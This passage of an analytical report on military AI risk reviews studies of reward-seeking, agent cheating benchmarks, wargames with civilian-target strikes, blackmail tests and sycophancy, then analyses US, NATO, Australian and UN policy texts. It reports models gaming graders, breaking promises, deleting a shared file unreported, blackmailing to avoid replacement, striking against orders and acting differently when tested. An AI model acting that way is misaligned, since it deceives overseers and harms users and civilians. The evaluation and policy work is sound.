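Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming, with an automated grader scoring each attempt. A model may learn to do what the developer wants, or whatever the grader will score highly. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, devised a way to detect the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking.

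They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and a rival authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents did not describe how any model behaved, so there was no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style:

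gap = (rate when the grader wants the style and the rival does not) − (rate when the rival wants it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. For the main coding results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that a change still shows up when a model already uses a style nearly all the time.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already favoured the grader.

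They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each other authority grew between the earliest and latest snapshots. Gaps between the other authorities changed little. The growth was pronounced on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence on the other two was mixed.

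The earlier experiment tested the use of quotation marks, which is harmless, so the researchers repeated it with honesty. The documents for one copy of the model described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The documents for the other copy described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke it in 87 per cent of runs when the grader was described as rewarding completion and in 9 per cent when it was described as rewarding honesty, a gap of 78 points. For the early snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

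The 87 per cent figure was close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any of the documents. The large change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. Such a model may keep its promises throughout an evaluation and break them once it has different information about what earns a high score.

OpenAI did not release these snapshots to the public, and safety training might have changed the result. The experiment shows what training for ability alone can produce. It covers a narrow range of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to those.

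### Agents that cheat on ordinary tasks

Reward hacking, or cheating, is when an agent satisfies the check on a task without properly doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary along the way. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

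OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent each, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The estimates are rough because there were so few repeats, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The ranking of the best models is therefore uncertain, though they clearly cheated less than the worst. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so a buyer cannot judge a model by its maker. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

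The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked cheated in its own tests of hacking skill, which require a model to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the exercise. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (over 475 runs). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats its figures as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed cases. There was no clear pattern of more capable models cheating more or less often, and AISI concludes from this that the details of training matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

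AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model intended to deceive, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. But the user gets a false result either way. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, or where unintended actions have serious consequences, as in military decision-making.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2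 per cent of the rest. This matters to any headquarters that plans to have agents check one another, because such checks work best when the agents' errors are independent.

### Models in simulated wars

In the best-known early wargames with language models, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of rival nations (summarised in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model simulated the consequences. All five escalated at the start, some of them suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. In 2025 Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with 12 newer models,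 some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those strikes are closer to model-originated risk than escalation alone, since a model may escalate because its instructions seem to call for it.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's design to study how models choose targets. The study ran 90 simulations of an air conflict using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all since superseded. In each simulation, one model ran all six unnamed nations for 14 turns. The setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, with everything else the same. Each turn, a nation chose up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes.

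Drinkall counted strikes on five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, as apparent breaches of the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Strikes on five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, were legally ambiguous. Each of the ten targets also had an expected number of civilian casualties, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. The last column of the table gives the average of these numbers across the civilian and dual-use strikes the models chose.

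| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 and turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9, rising to 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4, rising to 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5, rising to 23.3 |

Six nations each made up to three choices on each of 14 turns, or at most 252 choices per simulation. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time, assuming it used all 252, yet most of its simulations included at least one such strike. A short trial could easily miss a failure this rare, and the casualty figures also rose as the simulations went on. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and it did not change significantly with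 the region.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The study does not explain why the models chose these targets, because Drinkall recorded their written reasoning but left its analysis to future work. Some nations had roles such as a "revisionist" state, and a model might bomb a hospital because it was playing a ruthless government convincingly. The study also had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether officers in the same game would have done better.

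### Telling commanders what they want to hear

The hypothetical summariser that left out evidence of a clinic had a different fault: sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Jonathan Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) argues that sycophancy in military AI is a risk in its own right. The paper relies on analysis and does not measure how often fielded systems are sycophantic towards commanders.

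Civilian evidence shows that the tendency towards sycophancy is real. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on Gray Swan's separate sycophancy benchmark. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 328 of the 3,607 complaints as sycophancy. Neither source involves intelligence reports or officers. The matched test described earlier for the major's summariser would measure military sycophancy directly and be cheap to run.

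### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics object that such tests produce strange behaviour by putting models in strange situations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is particularly open to this objection. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. The rates therefore indicate what a model may do when it has few other options, but they can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would occur in an office.

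An artificial setting can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and 6.5 per cent when the reasoning described it as a test. Similarly, when Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly, some models identified the conflict as a test and chose the option that an evaluator would presumably want. This is one reason the researchers used training documents instead of instructions.

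The objection is weaker against Gray Swan's scenarios, which consist of everyday tasks, and weaker still against events outside the laboratory. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark left their test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Records of misbehaviour in ordinary use are plentiful but hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* rates 3.4 per cent of its reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 40.7 per cent as negligible. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of uneventful sessions to compare them with. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws partly on its compilers' own evaluations, contains 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. None of the agents in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the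 evidence, so an organisation that routinely monitored its agents could have caught every case.

### How much depends on the prompt?

Small changes to a prompt, the instruction a model receives, can have large effects. Vaid's agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which a person might take as permission to cut corners. Drinkall acknowledges that 15 of the 30 available actions involved physical attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and recommends further tests with other prompts and sets of actions.

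Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that a stricter prompt reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, which suggests that prompts were not the only cause. The study tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Under the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs. A strict version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced this to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four showed backfire effects, in which a prompt increased the cheating.

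Careful prompting is therefore a useful safeguard, and a fair comparison of models should report how results change with the prompt. But a tendency that appears only under some prompts is still a tendency of the model. Officers under pressure will not word their requests as carefully as researchers do, so testers need to include hurried and leading prompts.

### How far are the tests from fielded systems?

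Military systems may use special versions of a model, with further training, restricted tools and a person who approves each step. None of the tests described here measured such a system in operation. Drinkall does not claim to predict how one would behave, but argues that the risks could plausibly persist after retraining because entrenched biases are difficult to remove. Military models can also be built from commercial ones. Scale AI made Defense Llama for military planning by further training Meta's Llama 3. A related model, Llama 3.1, had the worst results in Drinkall's simulations.

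Retraining could make a model safer or less safe. A developer might teach it the law of war, or might weaken its refusals so that it will help plan attacks. The public test is a reason to examine the military version, but should not replace that examination. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its own counts of cheating are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Published rates differ even on similar material. Kouremetis contrasts NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from a public hacking benchmark with a far higher rate in the new experiment.

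### What ordinary reliability testing would catch

Armed forces already test equipment for faults, and a defence ministry could require reliability tests for AI systems without mentioning alignment. In a reliability test, testers run a system many times on representative tasks and count the failures. They would catch a vision system that fails in fog, or an X-ray program that fails at a new hospital, as long as the trials include those conditions. Given enough runs, they would probably also catch the civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations, because a strike on a hospital is visible in the log whatever caused it.

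Such a test can miss other failures because they look like success. The agent that ran to the right had a perfect record until the coin was moved, and the late o3 snapshot mostly kept its promises when its training documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. Cheating can also inflate the score. Under the ordinary prompt, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A procurement officer who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

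Testers need matched comparisons, like the one for the major's summariser, to find a learned tendency of this kind. Langosco moved the coin, and Højmark and colleagues swapped the preferences of the grader and its rivals. More trials of the usual sort would not help, because the right and wrong goals produce the same result in all of them. Højmark and colleagues add that the usual repair, training on new examples, may also fail with reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on any new examples, so the training will not correct it.

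Browne and Bailey similarly separate reliability from alignment in their proposal for military readiness checks. For reliability, they ask for "justified confidence", meaning evidence that the system performs reliably under varied conditions. For alignment, testers would try to provoke forbidden actions or recommendations, and a system would have to pass both checks. They admit that alignment testing cannot catch everything and that somebody must decide how much alignment is enough.

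Routine quality control may sometimes catch a model pursuing a wrong goal, since a good reliability programme may include some of these matched comparisons and the goal may show in ordinary use. But enough of the evidence concerns failures that routine quality control would miss to undermine the assumption that it will catch every way a tool can fail. Current models sometimes act against the wishes of their users or developers when nobody has asked them to, at rates that depend heavily on the model, the task and the prompt.

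Such tests cannot show that policymakers neglect the problem. AISI and NIST are both government bodies, and they measured the cheating themselves.

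## What military AI principles and directives say

AISI and NIST are civilian bodies, but an officer who buys or fields an AI system follows a defence ministry's own principles, directives and strategies. The critics' complaint is largely about such documents.

Military AI principles and directives rarely call AI a tool. None of these four recent texts does: the US Department of War's strategy memorandum (2026), the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), NATO's revised AI strategy (2024), and the December 2025 draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). The NATO strategy uses the word "tools", but for things like assessment templates. A document can still treat AI as neutral without using the word, for example by naming only enemies as a source of harm, so the four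 reading questions are more useful than a search for "tool".

### The texts and the answers

Much of the vocabulary of military AI policy comes from the United States. In February 2020 its Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for autonomous weapons. NATO's members endorsed six similar principles in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence published a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022 and followed it in 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on putting the policy into practice.

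Some of the international texts are voluntary. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a Call to Action in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in 2024. Australia's policy is meant to implement all three.

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings began in 2014, and states set up the formal group in 2016. States adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. In September 2026, the group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, and in November a review conference adopted a mandate for the next stage.

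| Text | Who or what acts | Who or what causes harm | Model-originated failures it names | Remedy and who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | Personnel, and systems that show behaviour | The department's own systems | Unintended behaviour, unintended bias | The department must build in ways to detect problems and switch systems off |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Weapons that select and engage targets, and their commanders | The department's own weapons | Engagements outside the commander's intentions | Robust design and testing, and a weapon that stops or asks the operator |
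| NATO principles, 2021, and strategy, 2024 | Allies and adversaries | Mostly adversaries in the examples | Unintended behaviour (2021), unintended bias in data (2024) | Allies build testing facilities and promote responsible use |
| UK policy, 2022 | People responsible for systems | The ministry's own systems | Unintended bias and harm, including after a system changes | Those people must act in advance to reduce the risk |
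| Political Declaration, 2023 | States | States' own systems | Unintended behaviour, unintended bias | States should add safeguards such as deactivation |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | States and AI applications | Design flaws, unintended consequences, misuse | Bias, unintended consequences | Voluntary national measures |
| Australian settings, 2025 | Named officials, and AI functions that make decisions | The department's own systems | Unintended bias, harm and outcomes | A named official tests, documents and accepts the risk at each stage |
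| UN guiding principles, 2019 | People, never machines | Hackers and terrorists, among others | None specifically | States assess and reduce risks during development |
| UN elements, September 2026 | Systems capable of attacking, and the states that use them | Weapons whose effects people cannot foresee | A system changing its own mission | States keep control and reduce risks throughout a weapon's life |
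| UN mandate, November 2026 | States | Procedural wording only | Procedural wording only | States elaborate an instrument by consensus, with 2028 as the aim |
| US memorandum, January 2026 | Officials, commanders and vendors | Slow adoption, enemies, biased developers | "Imperfect alignment", possibly | Objectivity benchmarks within 90 days, contract wording within 180 |

Only the US memorandum and the UN mandate give dates for what they ask. Most of the others set standing duties.

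Several of the American texts may soon change. The January memorandum orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, which would include the 2020 principles. In March, Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as the latest. President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days in June, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Washington Post*. NATO's 2024 strategy keeps its 2021 principles, and Australia expects to update its policy settings as the technology changes.

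### Unintended behaviour

The US "governable" principle contradicts the idea that AI has no tendencies of its own. It requires the Defense Department to engineer systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to ensure that people can disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". There would be no reason to require this if systems only ever did what their operators wanted. NATO's 2021 principle of governability and the Political Declaration repeat the requirement almost word for word, so one of the most widely copied sentences in military AI policy is about the system's own behavior.

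An off switch helps only if somebody notices the behaviour in time. If a drone turns towards the wrong village, people can see a reason to switch it off. But in the invented case of the major and the clinic, the summary looked complete, and nobody would have thought of disengaging the model until after the strike. The principle also calls for detection, but it doesn't specify what testers should look for.

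Directive 3000.09 has a similar weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), an autonomous weapon must keep to limits of time, place and circumstance that match its commander's intentions, or else end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. It must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and it must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning. The retesting rule is a good defence against a weapon whose behaviour drifts after approval. The stop-or-ask rule works only if the weapon can detect that it is no longer acting as its commander intended. A model with a misgeneralised goal, like the convoy planner that had learned to look for paved roads, would carry on because it would still be meeting the goal it had learned.

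The directive also covers only weapons, so the major's summariser would fall outside it, however advanced the model was.

The UK's policy comes closer to describing misgeneralisation. Its bias and harm mitigation principle covers unintended harm that arises as a system learns, changes or is put to a new use. A misgeneralised goal is most likely to do damage when the system is put to a new use.

### Australia's accountable officers

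The Australian Department of Defence states that "accountability cannot be transferred to a technology", but it does not claim that the technology is passive. It requires an identifiable official to answer for "the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions", wording that attributes decisions to the functions themselves. The department also adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". Users may not know all the objectives of a system that has implicit ones.

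Responsibility passes from one Accountable Officer to the next as a system moves from acquisition into service. Each must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, and explain them to the next officer before handing over. In the clinic case, an inquiry could follow these records back from the major's unit to whoever had accepted the model. If nobody had tested it for slanted summaries, the inquiry might find that in the records too.

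However, the settings do not mention any failure as specific as a slanted summary. They require AI to perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", a standard that the coin-chasing agent would have met until the researchers moved the coin. They also require systems to let people detect and correct unintended harm only "where it can be reasonably anticipated". This limit is fair to the officer, who cannot guard against something nobody could foresee, but many of the failures in the tests of models surprised the models' developers.

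What an officer can reasonably anticipate changes over time. Before researchers published tests of cheating and sycophancy by AI systems, an officer could have pleaded ignorance of both. By late 2026 that excuse was much weaker, so the same clause now requires more of an officer than it would have a few years earlier.

The Australian settings hardly mention misuse. They describe cyber threats as something AI can help defend against and call for resilience to interference, but they don't discuss terrorists or criminals using chatbots. The department wrote them to govern its own use of AI, and nearly all the risks in them concern its own systems and staff.

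### Safety under an adversary's heading

NATO's 2024 strategy fits the critics' description better. One of its four aims is to guard against adversarial use of AI. Under a heading about adversarial interference and use, NATO writes that "safety concerns arising from emerging AI technologies are significant, particularly for military use". The next sentence commits the alliance to promoting "responsible use behaviours" and doesn't describe what might go wrong inside a model. The following paragraph lists harms that people cause deliberately: disinformation, gender-based violence carried out with technology, and information operations that could affect elections.

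The strategy raises a concern about the technology but proposes a remedy for users. That part of the document gives the impression that "safety" is mainly about hostile states.

Other parts of the strategy deal with the systems themselves. NATO wants a network of test centres, access to specialised laboratories and sandboxes, and facilities that can "determine if AI applications can be used safely" under varied technological and operational conditions. It also notes that frontier models, which can do many different tasks, carry different risks from narrow systems. These passages would authorise testers to look for bad dispositions, but NATO sets no date for these plans and does not describe which failures the centres should look for. The passage on misuse is much more concrete, which modestly supports the critics.

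### The UN talks

The UN's 2019 guiding principles are also more specific about outside threats than about harm that starts in the system. Under the principles, states that develop autonomous weapons should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups. For harm that starts in the system, the principles recommend risk assessment and mitigation during development but give no example. They also advise policymakers not to anthropomorphise the technology.

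Later drafts were more specific. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS would prohibit the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also calls for states to ensure that they can deactivate weapons in time, and that no weapon can significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning as it operates, without human involvement. A weapon that changed its own mission would be a clear case of unwanted autonomous action, and no other text in the table describes such a case so precisely.

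But the draft's provision on investigating incidents covers only those that may involve violations of international law. The United States had argued earlier in the talks that accidents and malfunctions are not in themselves violations. On that view, a state could decide that a weapon had malfunctioned and would then have no duty under this provision to find out why.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, analyses the report's central definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. In the United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals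 based on the designer's purpose or the system's primary function. The negotiators thus chose not to rely on people's purposes, which instrumentalists use to judge a device.

Sari thinks the definition may be broad. In a network of sensors and analytical software, a component might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to targeting, and might then need a legal review. A summarising model that fed an autonomous weapon could fall within the definition. The major's model probably would not, because a human approved the strike. A definition based on capability also does not measure how a weapon tends to behave. Two weapons may be equally capable of attacking a target even though one selects the wrong target far more often.

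### What the negotiators deleted

The final text is weaker than some delegations expected. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that American and Russian diplomats revised it intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. 凤凰网 adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) reports that ethical considerations and human review before strikes were also deleted. All three relay the *Washington Post*, which relied on three anonymous sources and documents it had seen, so they are one piece of evidence.

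Austria has publicly supported part of the account. In the United Nations transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. The December 2025 draft contains neither "predictable" nor "reliable", so negotiators seem to have added both words during 2026 and then removed them.

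The deletions included the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, which applies to the machine, and the requirement for human review before a strike, which applies to users. It is therefore unlikely that negotiators were thinking only about users. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. A government with that view would oppose new duties of either kind, whatever it believed about the nature of AI.

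Some requirements for the machine remained. According to the chair's summary, the agreed elements include measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life and a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects. Paragraph 36D seems to keep the limit on changing mission parameters, because Turkey stated for the record that it understands the paragraph to still allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not reflect all the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

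In November the review conference did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument. The group's 2023 mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The new mandate asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The two sides disagreed about whether rules should bind states, and could have done so even if they viewed the machines the same way.

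### "Imperfect alignment"

The US memorandum of 9 January 2026 is the most quoted of these texts and the hardest to interpret. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that it was one of three memoranda the Department of War issued that day. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave a speech on the same subject three days later. In the six-page memorandum, Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

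People who work on AI safety would naturally take this as a decision to accept models that do not quite do what their users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was admitting that models have tendencies of their own, and so are not neutral, but judging that delay is worse.

But he may have meant "imperfect alignment" to refer to offices that have not yet agreed on a common approach. In two other places, the memorandum uses the word for agreement between policies, saying that the strategy is "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and requiring that older guidance "aligns with" the new directives. The sentences around the disputed phrase deal with cycle times and adoption rates. The memorandum does not define the term, and the text alone does not show which meaning he intended. It also gives no estimate of the size of either risk, so readers cannot use it to check whether speed matters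 more.

The orders that follow are clearer. The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and make this "a primary procurement criterion". Officials must report each month on how fast the main projects deploy AI. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, or treating testing itself as a blocker. The sentence ends by referring to "other policies" that inhibit fielding, which favours the second reading.

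Thirty days is enough to run a matched comparison like the one for the major's summariser, if somebody has prepared it beforehand. But testers would have to repeat it for every new release, because models from the same company can differ widely, as Gray Swan found. One of the projects Hegseth wants to accelerate, Agent Network, develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where an undetected fault could do serious harm.

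Congress has taken a different approach. INSS's *artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* notes that both armed services committees wrote AI provisions into their versions of the annual defence bill for 2026. These provisions direct the secretary to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to manage, oversee and assess models. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive such a requirement once it was law.

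### Neutral models and ideological "tuning"

A later passage on what "Responsible AI" should mean makes neutrality a condition of purchase. It bars the Department of War from using models whose ideological "tuning" keeps them from giving "objectively truthful responses". Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity".

The memorandum requires AI models to be neutral, which conflicts with the claim that AI is already a neutral tool. Its ban on slanted models implies that training can give a model a lasting tendency, that this tendency can distort what users read, and that buyers should test for it before signing a contract. Critics of the neutral-tool framing have asked for similar measures.

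The disagreement is about which tendencies matter. Hegseth names diversity policies and "social ideology", and the word "tuning" implies that a developer introduced the bias deliberately. Such a bias is the developer's choice rather than a model-originated risk. It resembles Winner's examples, in which a builder uses a device to get a political result. An official who followed the passage closely would examine the developer's politics and might overlook sycophancy, which a model can learn without anyone intending it.

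The benchmark could still detect more faults than it was meant to. A summary that leaves out three reports because they point to a clinic is not objectively truthful, whatever the developer's politics. Including cases that vary only the user's stated belief would test for the sycophancy that led to the deaths in the clinic, but a sycophantic summariser could get full marks if all the questions were about race, gender and American politics. The memorandum permits either design, and the officials who write the questions will choose between them.

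"Objectivity" is also hard to define for a model that has to make judgements. An intelligence summary must leave out most of its source material, so a model needs some tendency to select certain facts over others. Developers train that tendency into the model, which means the department cannot buy a useful model that is untuned. It can ask for a model whose selections do not depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as the major's hunch.

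### "Any lawful use"

The same paragraph requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits.

The memorandum comes closest to instrumentalism in this clause, where the supplier provides a capability, the user chooses its purpose, and only the law limits that choice. The democratic argument for this is that elected governments, rather than companies, would decide how armed forces fight. But the clause only determines who may choose the purpose, and doesn't ensure that the model pursues it faithfully. A model could fail badly by slanting its summaries, for example, which breaks no law, while everyone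 complied with the contract.

It is also unclear whether "usage policy constraints" means only contract terms or also a model's trained tendency to refuse some requests. Removing refusals would take more training, which may change the model's other behaviour. Testers would therefore need to check the altered version separately.

In one sense Hegseth is asking for alignment, because he wants a model that does whatever a lawful military user intends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that alignment can make misuse easier, and their warning applies to such a model. The memorandum does not discuss that danger. The threats it describes are enemies who adopt AI faster and officials who get in the way, so a preoccupation with misuse does not explain why it gives model failures low priority.

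### Differences between countries and over time

From 2020 to 2023, the American, NATO and international texts converged on a requirement that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The REAIM Blueprint of 2024 went further by listing design flaws and unintended consequences alongside misuse as sources of risk. The UN drafts became more precise about machines until the last days of the talks in September 2026. This record does not fit the claim that calling AI a tool in official documents steadily drove risks from the models themselves out of military policy.

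US policy changed most sharply, from calling for systems that people could govern in the 2020 principles to calling for systems that people can field quickly in the 2026 memorandum. The memorandum doesn't repeal the principles, and an official could try to follow both. But the order to align older guidance with the memorandum suggests that the memorandum would take precedence if the two conflicted.

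The Australian and American texts do not fit the critics' expectation that describing AI as an instrument is the main cause of neglecting unintended behaviour. The Australian settings state that humans are always accountable, a position often linked to the tool view, yet they deal almost entirely with what the department's own systems might do wrong. The American memorandum refers often to agents that plan and carry out operations, but it says much less about unintended behaviour. A sense of being in a race explains this difference better than the tool framing does. Hegseth calls military AI a race several times and wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

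Two documents are too few to establish that explanation. The Australian text sets rules for responsible use, while the American one is a strategy for rapid adoption, and each government also has documents of the other type. This difference in purpose might account for most of the contrast.

### How the choice of texts affects the result

Close reading can show which words a document uses and which agents and failures it mentions, but not whether the wording led anyone to neglect a risk. For example, the motive for deleting "predictable and reliable" is uncertain, even though the drafts show the change and press reports name the countries behind it.

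The choice of texts matters as much as how they are read. Principles for a ministry's own forces are bound to discuss that ministry's own systems, so a sample mostly of principles will favour the view that the framing does little harm. A sample of threat assessments would favour the critics, because threat assessments are meant to describe enemies. NATO's strategy both sets out principles and describes threats, and the balance of risks shifts noticeably between its parts.

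The texts also draw on one another. NATO's governability principle and the Political Declaration reuse American wording, and Australia's settings implement the Declaration, so counting each as a separate rejection of the neutral description would overstate how many governments had thought the matter through. The national documents here all come from the United States and its allies, while Russia and China appear only as parties to the UN talks. The public texts are incomplete, since the January memorandum has a classified annex that might contain strict tests for misbehaving models or none.

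The memorandum belongs in any such comparison because of its authority, but it is famous partly for one quotable and ambiguous sentence. Reviewers could avoid a bias toward quotable documents by including every AI document a ministry published in a given period, procurement rules and test manuals among them, and settling the list before anyone reads them.

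## What national strategies and company statements say

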